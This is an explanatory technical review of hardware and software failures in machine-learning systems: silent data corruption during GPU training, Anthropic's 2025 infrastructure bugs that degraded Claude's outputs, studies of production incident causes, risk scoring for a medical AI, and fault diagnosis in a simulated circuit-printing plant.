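In a study published in April 2026, Altenbernd and colleagues tested which bits and stages of training matter by flipping single bits while training a language model with 60 million parameters. They flipped the bits during the bfloat16 matrix multiplications that take up most of the training time. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect on the model's error. A fault in the forward pass usually caused a brief disturbance, whereas a fault in the backward pass corrupted the gradients. The gradients' overall size is normally about 2, but after some backward faults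 it rose to between 100 and 10¹⁹.

How often the fault struck made a large difference. The table gives the model's loss after 1,000 steps with one of the harmful bits.

| Share of steps with a fault | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

In longer runs with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, each injected fault set the run back about 30 to 40 steps. The researchers acknowledge that they injected faults far more often than faults occur in real clusters, and they chose the most harmful places to inject them.

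Tyagi and colleagues, also in April, studied permanent defects, which can recur throughout a run. They simulated defects in the circuit design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU and recorded over 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They then replayed these patterns in 7,664 complete training runs of two small language models, each on 16 GPUs with one treated as faulty. Depending on the model and the number format, 57–76% of the runs ended within 1% of normal quality. When the defect affected 1% of steps or fewer, its effect was indistinguishable from the normal variation between runs.

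The remaining runs matter more because some looked healthy. In a pattern that Tyagi and colleagues call gradual drift, the parameters moved steadily away from those of the fault-free model, but the loss curve was almost the same as in a normal run, so monitoring the loss would not have caught the fault. Some of these models did worse than the fault-free one on two language tests.

The number format affected how often a fault crashed the run and how often the run finished with a changed model. With the smaller model, 16.7% of runs in FP16 crashed and 11.0% finished with a changed, mostly worse, model. In an 8-bit format, 41.9% crashed but only 0.5% finished with a changed model. A crash is easier to deal with than a changed model. Tyagi and colleagues attribute the crashes to the narrow range of low-precision formats, but range cannot be the full explanation, because bfloat16 has a much wider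 range than FP16 and its runs crashed more often (26.9%).

The two April studies disagree about the backward pass. Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in the gradients of the parameters did little harm. The 16 GPUs average those gradients, which divides one GPU's error by 16, and the optimizer smooths out much of the rest. Errors in the forward pass and in the gradients passed between layers were more harmful because they act before any averaging. The single-GPU experiment had no other GPUs to average with. Averaging protects only against moderate errors, since a sixteenth of 1.7 × 10³⁸ is still about 10³⁷.

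In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (May 2026), Tung, Huang and colleagues examined whether flipping single bits is a realistic model of a broken chip. They simulated a data-centre GPU at the level of individual logic gates for more than three million simulator hours, running 63 small test programs with one point in the circuit fixed at 0 or 1 each time. About 25,000 cases ended in silent corruption, with about 600 million wrong values in all.

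| Kind of wrong value | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero in place of the right number | 50.68% |
| Another ordinary number | 48.31% |
| NaN or infinity | 1.01% |

Many programs check for NaN and infinity because these are easy to recognise, but they made up only 1.01% of the wrong values. The check misses zeros and plausible wrong numbers. It probably catches more than 1% of defects, though, because one defect can corrupt many values and a wrong value can turn into NaN later in the calculation. Fewer than 40% of the corrupted ordinary numbers had just one flipped bit, so experiments that flip one bit at a time simplify what real defects do. The exponent bits were the least likely to flip, which may help explain why so many training runs survive.

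In August, Xia and colleagues asked whether the faults that disrupt training most when they occur also do the most lasting damage. They trained two models of about 130 million parameters and, in 1% of steps, corrupted 100,000 values in one component of a chosen layer. They recorded the largest increase in loss during training and the increase that remained at the end.

Ranking the faults by their immediate jump in loss gave a different order from ranking them by the error left at the end. In a language model's attention step, the model compares each token's "query" with the "keys" of the other tokens to decide how much weight to give each one, then averages their "values" using those weights. Faults in the values caused some of the largest immediate jumps in loss, but later correct updates mostly repaired them. Faults in the queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but left the largest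 errors at the end. The attention step turns queries and keys into weights between 0 and 1, so even a wildly wrong query produces ordinary-looking output, but the model then learns from having attended to the wrong tokens. An engineer who investigated only the biggest spikes in loss would miss these faults.

Corrupting 100,000 values at once is a severe test. Xia and colleagues repeated it with fewer faults, in a different layer and with a different number of corrupted values, and queries and keys remained among the most vulnerable points each time.

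### How often it happens in real clusters

The most quoted production rates for silent data corruption are getting old. Google estimated in 2023 that it would disturb the training of its Gemini models every one to two weeks. Meta reported in 2024 that it had counted six such interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.

In July 2026, Lei, Zheng and colleagues published a newer figure from ByteDance in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*. Their detector found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, or one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. Meta's Llama 3 run had one per 3.5 million GPU-hours if all 16,384 GPUs ran the whole time, and a higher rate if they didn't. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have an incident every 19 hours at ByteDance's rate and every 35 hours at Meta's.

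Meta counted corruption that interrupted a job, while ByteDance's detector ran all the time and could also find corruption that interrupted nothing, so the gap between their figures doesn't show that ByteDance has worse hardware. Both companies counted only the corruption they noticed, so the true rates are probably higher. ByteDance's 13 faulty GPUs amount to about three per thousand GPUs per year, which is roughly comparable to Meta's one device in a thousand.

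### Checking by repeating the computation

The surest way to catch a wrong answer is to repeat the computation on different hardware and compare the results. This doubles the amount of computation, and a mismatch does not show which result is wrong. Running the computation three times makes it possible to take the majority result, but few companies could afford to triple a training run that already uses thousands of GPUs.

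Checking a matrix multiplication with a checksum takes less computation than repeating it. Suppose a chip multiplies the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the vector (5, 6). The right answer is (17, 39), which adds up to 56. The matrix's columns sum to 4 and 6, and multiplying these sums by the vector gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 6, also 56. If the chip returns (17, 47), the total is 64 and the check fails. The chip also runs operations that lack such a rule, and the method does not extend easily to them. According to Altenbernd and colleagues, checksums had little success in the 2025 experiments on real faulty machines, probably because the defects lay outside the matrix units.

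Another approach checks for errors using computation that training already repeats. To save memory, large training jobs commonly discard the results of the forward pass and compute them again when the backward pass needs them. *SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, compares the two sets of results, so that much of the second computation needed for the check is already part of training.

Zheng and colleagues' system repeats the computation only when the loss jumps or a program fails for no clear reason. It reloads the last checkpoint, gives two halves of the cluster the same data, and compares short fingerprints of the results. This requires training to be identical bit for bit on every run, which is hard because the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when the computer adds the 1 first, and 1 when it adds the 1 last. ByteDance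 therefore fixes the order in which GPUs add and exchange numbers, with almost no loss of speed.

Replaying the actual job matters because defects can depend on the data. In ByteDance's experience, standard stress tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs, and one defective GPU erred in only about one replay in 100 million. But a system that waits for a symptom will not find the gradual drift that Tyagi and colleagues describe.

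| Method | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Compute everything twice | 2 times the computation |
| Compute everything three times | 3 times the computation |
| Fingerprint the output of every GPU routine (Zheng and colleagues) | 683.9% more time |
| Replay and compare after a symptom (Zheng and colleagues) | under 4% |
| Cheap continuous check, then verification (Lei and colleagues) | 0.86% |
| Watch for abnormal updates and redo the step (Altenbernd and colleagues) | about 1% |
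| Recompute queries and keys, watch the rest (Xia and colleagues) | 1.65–6.76% |

Each team measured its own method on its own models, so the overheads aren't directly comparable. When Xia and colleagues tested Altenbernd and colleagues' method on two other models, its overhead was 11–12% instead of 1%.

Xia and colleagues also have a method for the backward pass that needs no repetition. They multiply the loss by 2¹⁵ before the pass and divide the gradients by 2¹⁵ afterwards, which leaves the update unchanged. During the pass, a gradient of 2⁻¹⁰ (about 0.001) becomes 32, whose top exponent bit is 1. Flipping that bit then shrinks the gradient almost to zero, whereas without the scaling it would multiply the gradient by 3.4 × 10³⁸. The scaling also changes some lower exponent bits from 1 to 0, so flipping them can now enlarge the number, but by a factor of 2⁶⁴ at most.

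These figures all concern training. Inference has no shared update, so one wrong calculation may spoil only one answer, but a chip with a lasting defect keeps producing wrong answers. Meta says a fault in its inference clusters can affect thousands of users before engineers isolate the machine. Meta can sample the outputs of individual neurons and look for values outside their usual pattern, but this takes a lot of computing at scale. Its routine tests, run during maintenance, cover the whole fleet only once every 45 to 60 days.

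### Three bugs at Anthropic, August–September 2025

Healthy chips can also produce wrong answers if the software that runs them is faulty. In early August 2025, some users reported that Claude's answers had worsened. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three infrastructure bugs that overlapped in time.

| Bug | In effect | Models | Effect on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
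| Requests went to the wrong servers | From 5 August; fix on 4 September | Sonnet 4 | Lower quality |
| Wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 (until 28 August), Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; obvious errors in code |
| Compiler error | From 25 or 26 August; rolled back on 4 September (Haiku 3.5) and 12 September (Opus 3) | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Likely words sometimes missing from consideration |

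The routing bug sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version of Sonnet 4 that could read up to a million tokens at once. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread load between servers caused many more short requests to be misrouted, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Routing was also "sticky", so if a user's first request went to the wrong server, later requests would probably go there too. As a result, some people had a bad experience throughout while others noticed nothing.

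The compiler error was the hardest to find. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. To choose the next word, Claude computes a probability for each candidate, discards the least likely ones and draws at random from the rest. Anthropic's software computed the probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler could convert some steps to 32 bits for speed, so different steps could rank different words as the most likely.

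Rounding can make a language model discard its most likely next word. In an invented example, that word has a probability of 0.4010, which bfloat16 rounds to 0.4004. If one step sets the cut-off at the unrounded 0.4010 and another compares the rounded value with it, the word falls below the cut-off.

In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most likely word sometimes disappeared, and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers fixed the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also hidden a separate bug in a fast approximate routine for finding the most likely words. This routine sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for some model configurations and some numbers of requests processed together. Its behaviour also changed with the operations that ran before or after it, and even with whether debugging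 tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic switched to an exact routine, which was slightly slower.

The three bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints together looked like random decline rather than a fault with one cause. Early reports were hard to distinguish from the usual complaints. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately linked them to the load-balancing change, because the change was routine. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, which made it harder to find examples and reproduce the bugs.

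Anthropic tests its models on benchmarks and releases changes to a small group first, but these checks missed the bugs too. It says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task may still succeed after a wrong word, and partly because it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. A routing fault can also have little effect on an average. Suppose that correctly routed requests succeed 80% of the time and misrouted ones 60%. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall success rate falls by 0.16 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions the standard error is about 1.3 points, so the drop is too small to detect. Even if 16% are misrouted, the overall rate falls by only 3.2 points, although a user whose requests all go to the wrong server sees a 20-point fall. An evaluation that bypasses the live routing would show no drop at all.

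According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), all three bugs had mitigations in place by 12 September, more than five weeks after the routing bug began. Anthropic said afterwards that it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, develop evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and test new releases for unexpected characters.

Some infrastructure faults are harder to notice than a dead fog node. A routing mistake and a compiler error made Claude seem like a worse model to its users. But when users made a similar complaint about Claude Code in spring 2026, Anthropic found that its inference systems were unaffected.

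## Which layer causes the most failures in production?

Nobody seems to have counted real failures by *FAIR*'s three layers, and Zeng and colleagues only simulated failures. The nearest evidence is five studies of other machine-learning systems, mostly online services, and their findings differ. In companies' own incident records, most failures began in infrastructure, configuration or the software that serves the model. When researchers asked practitioners, inaccurate model outputs came first.

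### What companies record

In the oldest study, *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) reviewed well over a decade of outages in one large pipeline at Google. They classified each outage by whether machine learning caused it and by whether it came from the pipeline being a distributed system, one that runs on many cooperating computers. They concluded that most outages had little to do with machine learning. Huyen (2022), in *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, gives the figures as 60 of 96. Typical causes were scheduler errors and incorrect joins of data from several sources.

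McGlohon's *Demystifying ML in Production* classifies 30% of the outages in the same review as "inherent to ML" and 40% as "inherent to distributed systems". An outage could be both or neither, so between 30% and 60% were neither, depending on how much the two categories overlap. The 30% is lower than the 37.5% implied by the other account, in which 60 of 96 outages did not have a machine-learning cause. McGlohon's "inherent" may be a stricter test. Both accounts cover past outages in one pipeline at one company, before today's language-model services.

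For *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) collected hundreds of thousands of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. The incidents came from Microsoft services such as Azure OpenAI, which gives customers access to OpenAI's GPT models. To study causes and symptoms, they read a much smaller set by hand. They included only high-severity incidents with a detailed root-cause analysis and excluded false alarms. Company policy kept them from publishing the size of that set.

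| Root cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | Worn-out GPUs, network and storage faults |
| Configuration | 24.5% | Too few copies of a model running during maintenance |
| Code bug | 21.5% | An upload step that accepted a malformed dataset |
| Customer's use of the service | 14.1% | Queries that overloaded the processor |
| Operation error | 12.7% | Expired credentials |

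No single cause dominates, but the symptoms are less evenly spread. Degraded performance, meaning slow or failing services, made up 49.8% of cases, and failures to deploy a model or its resources made up 35.7%. The remaining 14.5% were "invalid inference", in which the service returned a bad result without an error. Most of those were low-quality answers, and the rest were faults in the filters that block harmful content.

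The 14.5% figure probably underestimates how often answers go wrong. The sample includes only high-severity incidents, so it may miss modest drops in quality. Chen and colleagues also say that users, rather than monitors, often find invalid inference.

In the larger set, people detected 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services. Monitor alarms were false 11.0% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the other services. Mitigation took about 72% longer on average (1.12 against 0.65, in a unit Microsoft does not disclose). Some of this gap may be because the generative-AI services were newer, with 45.9% still in development or preview. They also had less varied monitoring, with about 26 distinct monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, against 74 elsewhere.

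A later Microsoft study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), is narrower. It examines 156 incidents from April to June 2025 in a service that mainly runs language models. These were all the incidents rated 2 or 2.5 on a scale from 0 (most critical) to 4.

The inference engine, the program that loads a model and answers requests, accounted for 60% of the incidents. Infrastructure accounted for 20%, model configuration for 16% and operational mistakes for 4%. About 40% of the engine failures were timeouts, and 29% came from running out of resources such as GPU capacity. Monitors detected 74% of the incidents before customers reported them, compared with 62% in Chen and colleagues' data, although the two studies cover different services and severities.

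Ranganathan and colleagues also list an error code for each of the 156 incidents. About 74% were code 500, which means an error inside the server. A model that answered every request on time but with slightly worse answers would return the code for success, so we can learn a lot from this sample about failures that raise errors but almost nothing about silent ones.

### What users and practitioners report

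People who download an open model and run it on their own machines have other problems. For *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues started with 5,302 issues that users of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models had posted on GitHub by 23 April 2025. They searched these for words such as "error", "crash", "slow" and "incorrect", then read the results to remove feature requests, general questions and duplicates, which left 705 confirmed failures.

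They attribute 45.7% of the failures to the environment and infrastructure, 25.4% to users' configuration and usage, 14.3% to software defects and 11.8% to data and inputs. They could not determine the cause of the remaining 2.8%. Most of the environment and infrastructure failures involved incompatible software, such as a library of the wrong version, rather than broken hardware. These made up about 32% of all the reports. Another 5% involved machines that were too small for the model, and 8% involved trouble spreading a model over several GPUs.

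Crashes accounted for 61.1% of the 705 user reports and wrong output for 33.9%. In the rest, the program hung or ran slowly. Wrong output was more than twice as common as in the severe Microsoft incidents. The split is similar in developers' bug reports. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites a study of 929 bugs in five inference engines, in which over 35% had symptoms other than a crash, such as wrong output or a hang. The equivalent figure for the user reports is 39%.

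The survey of 91 practitioners by Naveed and colleagues is the only one of the five in which the quality of predictions comes first.

| Problem in a running system | Share |
|---|---|
| Model performance (accuracy and correctness) | 38% |
| Response time | 25% |
| Infrastructure | 14% |
| Security and privacy | 11% |
| Fairness | 8% |
| Consistency and reliability | 3% |
| Accessibility | 1% |

Slow responses and infrastructure together come to 39%, so even here model performance leads only if those two are counted separately. The researchers recruited 63 of the respondents mainly through LinkedIn and X, and another 28, who were paid, through Prolific, a recruitment site for research. Two-thirds worked in teams of ten people or fewer, and 35% lived in Pakistan. The group is varied but is not a random sample of the industry.

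The percentages also measure something different from what the incident studies measure. Respondents described problems in their own words and the researchers grouped the descriptions into themes, so a problem someone had once can count as much as one that recurs weekly.

### Why the answers differ

One reason is that outages are more likely to be recorded. As Huyen points out, they usually break something visible, whereas a drop in accuracy shows up only if someone measures it in production. Murphy and Underwood, in *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, cite a 2024 report in which half of the practitioners surveyed did not monitor their model's performance in production. In Naveed and colleagues' survey, 23% of respondents did not monitor their systems at all.

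Murphy and Underwood explain that a quality alert needs a specific measure and a threshold that stays meaningful over time, and both are hard to find for a system that answers open-ended questions. A team can put alerts on the infrastructure instead, but these miss many of the things that matter. Faults in the code that transforms data can also go unnoticed for long periods, according to *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025).

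This can distort the shares a great deal. Suppose a service has 100 failures in a year, half of them outages and half slow declines in quality. If engineers log 48 of the outages and 16 of the declines, 75% of the logged failures will be outages. A researcher who classified every entry correctly would still overestimate the share of outages, because most of the declines were never logged.

A second reason is that people see only the part of a system they deal with. A cloud provider's engineers install the libraries, so their customers never run into version conflicts, the biggest problem for people who run models themselves. Those people, however, don't see a provider's overloaded load balancer. Researchers also choose which failures to include. For example, *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) covers 150 incidents but leaves out cloud outages unless the system's own design made them worse.

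The failure categories also mix symptoms with causes. "Model performance" describes what a practitioner saw, while "configuration" describes what an investigator found afterwards, and one failure can be both. Underwood (2021) says in *SRE for ML* that once a model is stable, its quality problems often come from the surrounding systems, such as a stalled pipeline or a wrong serving setting. An executive at a monitoring company told Huyen he estimated that human error caused 80% of the data drifts his service caught. That is one person's guess, but if it is roughly right, a good part of the 38% in the practitioner survey began outside the data.

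Some causes lie outside the system. In another talk, Underwood (2021) tells an invented story about a yarn shop whose recommendations turn strange. The model is fine, but a supply-chain problem has left the shop without the products its customers want.

The mix of failures also changes over time. Huyen predicted in 2022 that as tools matured, ordinary software failures would make up a smaller share of the total and failures specific to machine learning a larger one. The GitHub reports fit this prediction. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the share of reports about wrong output rose from 14.0% to 29.4%, and Yu and colleagues interpret such shifts as a sign that the software is maturing.

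Total reports fell by 68%, from 107 for Llama 2 to 34 for Llama 3. Reports of wrong output fell from roughly 15 to 10, but their share of the total rose because crash reports fell much faster, from about 87 to 21. These counts are not failure rates, because nobody knows how many people ran each model or how often.

### Fitting the categories to the three layers

None of the five studies sorted failures into data, AI pipeline and cyber-physical layers, so the table places their categories in these layers as well as the descriptions allow. A question mark shows a doubtful placement.

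| Study | Data layer | AI pipeline layer | Cyber-physical layer | No clear layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papasian and Underwood (96 outages) | None listed | Inherent to machine learning, 30% (?) | Inherent to distributed systems, 40% (?) | Neither, at least 30% |
| Chen and colleagues (severe incidents, number withheld) | Missing checks on data, 6.7% (?) | Other code bugs, 14.8%; configuration, 24.5% (?); operation errors, 12.7% (?) | Infrastructure, 27.2% | Customer's use, 14.1% |
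| Ranganathan and colleagues (156 incidents) | None listed | Inference engine, 60% (?); model configuration, 16%; operational, 4% (?) | Infrastructure, 20% | None |
| Yu and colleagues (705 reports) | Corrupted files, 2% (?) | Incompatible software, 32%; user configuration, 25%; software defects, 14%; number formats, 9% (?) | Too little hardware, 5%; use of several GPUs, 8% (?) | Unknown, 3% |
| Naveed and colleagues (91 practitioners) | Model performance, 38% (?) | None listed | Response time, 25% (?); infrastructure, 14% (?) | Security, fairness and others, 23% |

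Some incidents are hard to assign to one layer, and there are enough of them to change the ranking. In Ranganathan and colleagues' study, timeouts and exhausted resources make up about 42% of all incidents. They are listed under the inference engine, but many occurred because the GPUs were overloaded. Moving them all to the cyber-physical layer would raise its share from 20% to about 62%. The researchers had the same difficulty with incidents that had several causes, and classified each by the cause mentioned first in its summary.

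Configuration failures are just as hard to assign to one layer. Chen and colleagues describe an outage that followed when engineers set up far fewer copies of a model than the service needed. The wrong setting suggests a pipeline fault, but the service lacked computing capacity. At Google, the outages inherent to distributed systems probably include the scheduler's mistakes, which *FAIR* would put in the pipeline layer because it assigns the software that ranks and deploys models to that layer.

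Yu and colleagues' "data and input" category contains hardly any data faults in *FAIR*'s sense, and none involving a drifting sensor or a wrong label. Most of it concerns quantization, which is storing a model's numbers with fewer bits so the model fits on a smaller machine. The rest consists of damaged files, such as model weights.

With the categories placed as in the table, the AI pipeline layer has the largest share of failures in three of the five studies. If all the doubtful entries move to other layers, it keeps the largest share only in Yu and colleagues' reports, where incompatible software, user configuration and software defects alone account for more than 70%. Those reports are good evidence about people who set up open models themselves, but weaker evidence about anyone else.

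The studies of language models found almost no failures in the data layer, partly because an operator who runs a finished model has no sensors to maintain. The faults in the model's training data happened earlier, often at another company, and they affect its answers without causing an incident. A factory takes new readings for every circuit, so the printing plant could have far more data faults than these studies suggest.

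### How often a failure happens and how much harm it does

The most common failure may do little harm. Suppose the printing plant's fog node crashes ten times a year, for an hour each time. The plant makes one circuit every 20 seconds, so 1,800 circuits a year get no prediction, and inspectors measure them by hand. In the same year, the sheath gas sensor drifts once, and nobody notices for 30 days, during which the plant makes 129,600 circuits. If 10% of those are defective and the drift cuts the classifier's recall from 90% to 70%, the system passes an extra 2,592 defective circuits.

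Ten of the eleven failures are crashes, but the drift causes all the extra bad circuits that leave the plant. If the plant ranked the layers by number of incidents, it would spend its maintenance budget on the fog node.

Engineers have a standard way to weigh frequency against harm, called failure mode and effects analysis. They list the ways each step of a process can fail and score each one from 1 to 10 on three scales. The product of the scores is the risk priority number:

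risk priority number = O × S × D

O is occurrence, from 1 (less than 0.01% of the time) to 10 (more than 5%). S is severity, from 1 (no effect) to 10 (catastrophic). D is difficulty of detection, from 1 (staff almost always catch the failure) to 10 (they catch it at most 20% of the time).

*Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2024) applies the method to a simplified hospital process. A scanner produces an image, an AI system processes it (for example, by marking tumours), and physicians use the result to decide on treatment. These are the paper's scores for some of the ways the AI step can go wrong.

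| Cause | Nearest layer | O | S | D | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | Cyber-physical | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Network failure | Cyber-physical | 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Improper input | Data | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Non-robust model | AI pipeline | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

Network failure is the most frequent of the four, but it scores only 16 because staff notice it at once. A non-robust model, which may give a wrong result on an input it ought to handle, scores high because a missed tumour could lead to the wrong treatment and nothing in the image would show that the AI had missed it. Improper input scores in between because Mercolli and colleagues expect it to produce a more or less obviously faulty result.

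These scores are expert judgements about an illustrative process, not measurements. The team assumed that the hospital knows nothing about the model's robustness, so it scored the model for the worst case. The scores also leave out any checks the hospital already has, as the method requires in a first round. In a later round, careful review by physicians could lower the model's D. The model would score 48 at D = 2, still the highest of the four, but only 24 at D = 1, which is below improper input.

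A product of 240 does not mean 48 times as much harm as a product of 5, because the highest occurrence score stands for a failure at least 500 times as frequent as the lowest but raises the product only tenfold. These products are useful for deciding what to look at first, but they should not be used to calculate expected losses.

The score in the input row looks too low for slow drift. Mercolli and colleagues are considering errors such as sending a scan from the wrong type of machine, which a physician would probably notice. There is no such visible sign when a sensor's readings have gradually risen by one standard deviation. With D = 10 instead of 3, improper input would score 100.

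The hardware row has a similar weakness. Its D of 1 fits a computer that stops, but not one with silent data corruption. Chen and colleagues found production cases in which faulty GPUs produced gibberish. A slightly misplaced tumour outline would be harder to spot than gibberish in text. If staff would almost never catch such an error, D becomes 10 and the score rises from 5 to 50. If the error could also mislead a physician as badly as a faulty model would, S becomes 8 and the score reaches 80. A hospital would do better to score a chip that stops and a chip that miscalculates separately, since they need different checks.

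## Can the cause be identified from the symptoms, and does the repair depend on it?

When the printing plant's predictions get worse, the operators can see the bad scores but not what caused them. They can move the work to another computer, replace the model or recalibrate a sensor, but the wrong choice leaves the fault in place. Zeng and colleagues tried to automate this decision. They built a test version of the printer's system, deliberately introduced their seven hazards, and trained a second model to identify the hazard from the measurements recorded for each task.

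### Five simulated printers from 95 circuits

The real data cover 95 printed circuits, each with six sensor traces and a label based on its measured resistance. That is too few for an experiment with many conditions, so the researchers used them to simulate five printers. They chose the best of 128 possible pipeline configurations on the real circuits and altered the last layer of its network in five ways. Each altered network determined which circuits counted as good for one printer. The researchers generated new circuits by stretching and otherwise distorting the 95 recordings. They deployed the three best pipelines for each printer, 15 in all, on five fog nodes (small computers such as Raspberry Pis) and a cloud server.

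A fixed network supplies the true label of every circuit, so the researchers know it immediately. The relationship between the traces and the label also never changes, so the experiment has no equivalent of a switch to less conductive ink, which would change P(y | x).

| Hazard | How the researchers imitated it | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Failed or contaminated sensors | Constant value, or a rising or falling trend, in place of the signal | 0, 10 or 20% of the ten inputs |
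| Low signal-to-noise ratio | Random noise added to the inputs | Absent or present |
| Distribution shift | Gaussian data mixed into the inputs | None, low or high |
| Class imbalance | Extra good circuits | 40, 25 or 10% bad circuits |
| Model singularity | Same prediction for the whole batch, with doubled computing time | 0, 1 or 2 of the 3 pipelines |
| Failed fog node | Node cut off and stopped | 0, 1 or 2 of the 5 nodes |
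| Disrupted communication | Many simultaneous downloads and uploads | 0, 1 or 2 of the 5 nodes |

Noise has two levels and the other six hazards have three, which gives

2 × 3⁶ = 1,458

combinations. A task is the prediction of labels for one batch of circuits from one printer. Zeng and colleagues ran five tasks for every combination, 7,290 in total, and at most two of each five suffered the hazards, because hazards are infrequent in a real plant.

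The experiment tests all 1,458 combinations of hazards, most of which are unlike anything an operator would meet. The combinations contain 4.5 hazards on average (one half for noise plus two-thirds for each of the other six), and only 13 contain exactly one. A single stuck sensor in an otherwise healthy plant is probably more typical, and the experiment barely covers such cases.

### How the diagnosis model works

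The system grades each finished task by the accuracy, precision and F1 score of its three pipelines. While the task runs, it also records traces of the computer's processor use, processor temperature, memory use, download speed, upload speed and volume of data sent. Zeng and colleagues call such runtime data a "side channel", because a computer produces it anyway and it may help show what went wrong.

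The diagnosis model has to combine a short list of scores with traces whose length depends on how long the task took. One encoder, a neural network that compresses its input, turns the scores into 16 numbers. Another turns each moment of the traces into 16 numbers. The model then adds up the moments:

f(S) = ρ( Σ φ(z) )

Here z is the compressed record of one moment, S is the set of all moments in the task, and φ and ρ are small neural networks. The result has the same size however long the task lasted. Together with the 16 numbers from the scores, it forms a list Z of 32 numbers for each task.

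Each hazard has its own attention head, a set of learned weights that picks out the numbers relevant to that hazard:

f_j(Z) = Z ⊙ softmax(W_j Z + b_j)

W_j and b_j are the parameters for hazard j. The softmax function turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

Suppose Z had only three entries, 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and the first mostly reflected processor time and the second the F1 score. The head for singular pipelines might learn the weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which give 1.6, 0.1 and 0.05. The head for class imbalance might learn 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, which give 0.2, 0.8 and 0.05. The first head therefore gives most weight to processor time, and the second to the F1 score. Two further layers then use each weighted list to predict whether that hazard is present. The model can report several hazards at once because it makes a separate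 prediction for each.

To see whether separate heads help, the researchers also trained a version with one head for all the hazards. They compared both versions with random forest and XGBoost, two established methods that combine many decision trees. The tree methods received fixed summaries of each trace, including its length and standard deviation.

### How well the model identified each cause

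The F1 scores below grade the diagnosis, not the printer's own classifier.

| Hazard | One head per hazard | One shared head | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Noise | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Distribution shift | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Class imbalance | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Model singularity | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
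| Failed fog node | – | – | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Disrupted communication | – | – | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Zeng and colleagues treated the two infrastructure hazards, a dead node and a flooded link, separately from the others because a task that meets either one returns no performance scores. Tree methods told the two apart with F1 scores of about 0.9. The paper lists performance scores as the input, but those are missing here, so the input was presumably the runtime traces. A flooded node keeps running and shows heavy traffic, while a disabled one shows nothing.

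Noise was the hardest hazard to identify. If precision and recall are both 0.70, the model misses three of every ten noisy tasks, and three of every ten noise alarms are wrong. The F1 score of 0.90 for sensor faults is impressive because the diagnosis model never receives the sensor readings. It has to infer the fault from how the predictions went wrong and how the computer behaved. A plant would do better to check the readings as well, since a stuck sensor leaves a flat line that a few lines of code could find.

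Class imbalance and model singularity appear relatively easy to diagnose in Zeng and colleagues' results, with both tree methods scoring 0.89 or more on each. The two methods score only 0.78 and 0.70 on distribution shift, although the paper's text describes it, along with class imbalance, as relatively easy to diagnose.

Singularity was probably easy to diagnose because the researchers imitated it partly by making the pipeline take twice as long. The average task took 360 seconds, so if each of the three pipelines accounts for 120, one singular pipeline stretches the task to 480 seconds and two stretch it to 600. The tree methods received the length of each trace, which may have been almost enough to identify the fault. A real degenerate model need not take longer. Its constant predictions would still distort the scores (a pipeline that calls every circuit good has a recall of 0), so the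 diagnosis might still work, but the 0.95 does not show how well it would work without the extra time.

A lower share of bad circuits reduces the F1 score but can leave accuracy unchanged, so comparing the two scores reveals class imbalance. However, anyone who can calculate these scores already knows which circuits were bad, and can measure the imbalance by counting them.

Diagnosing any hazard in the upper part of the table requires true labels. The simulation provides them as soon as the task ends, but a plant that measured the resistance of every circuit that quickly would not need a classifier. It could measure a sample instead, but 20 circuits with 3 or 4 bad ones among them give a very rough F1 score, which would make the diagnosis less reliable.

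The scores would also fall in a plant where hazards are rarer. Suppose one task in five has a sensor fault and the diagnosis has a precision and recall of 0.90. It then raises a false alarm on 2.5% of the tasks without a sensor fault. If only one task in a hundred had a sensor fault, the same diagnosis would produce 9 correct alarms and about 25 false ones per 1,000 tasks, and its F1 score would drop from 0.90 to 0.41.

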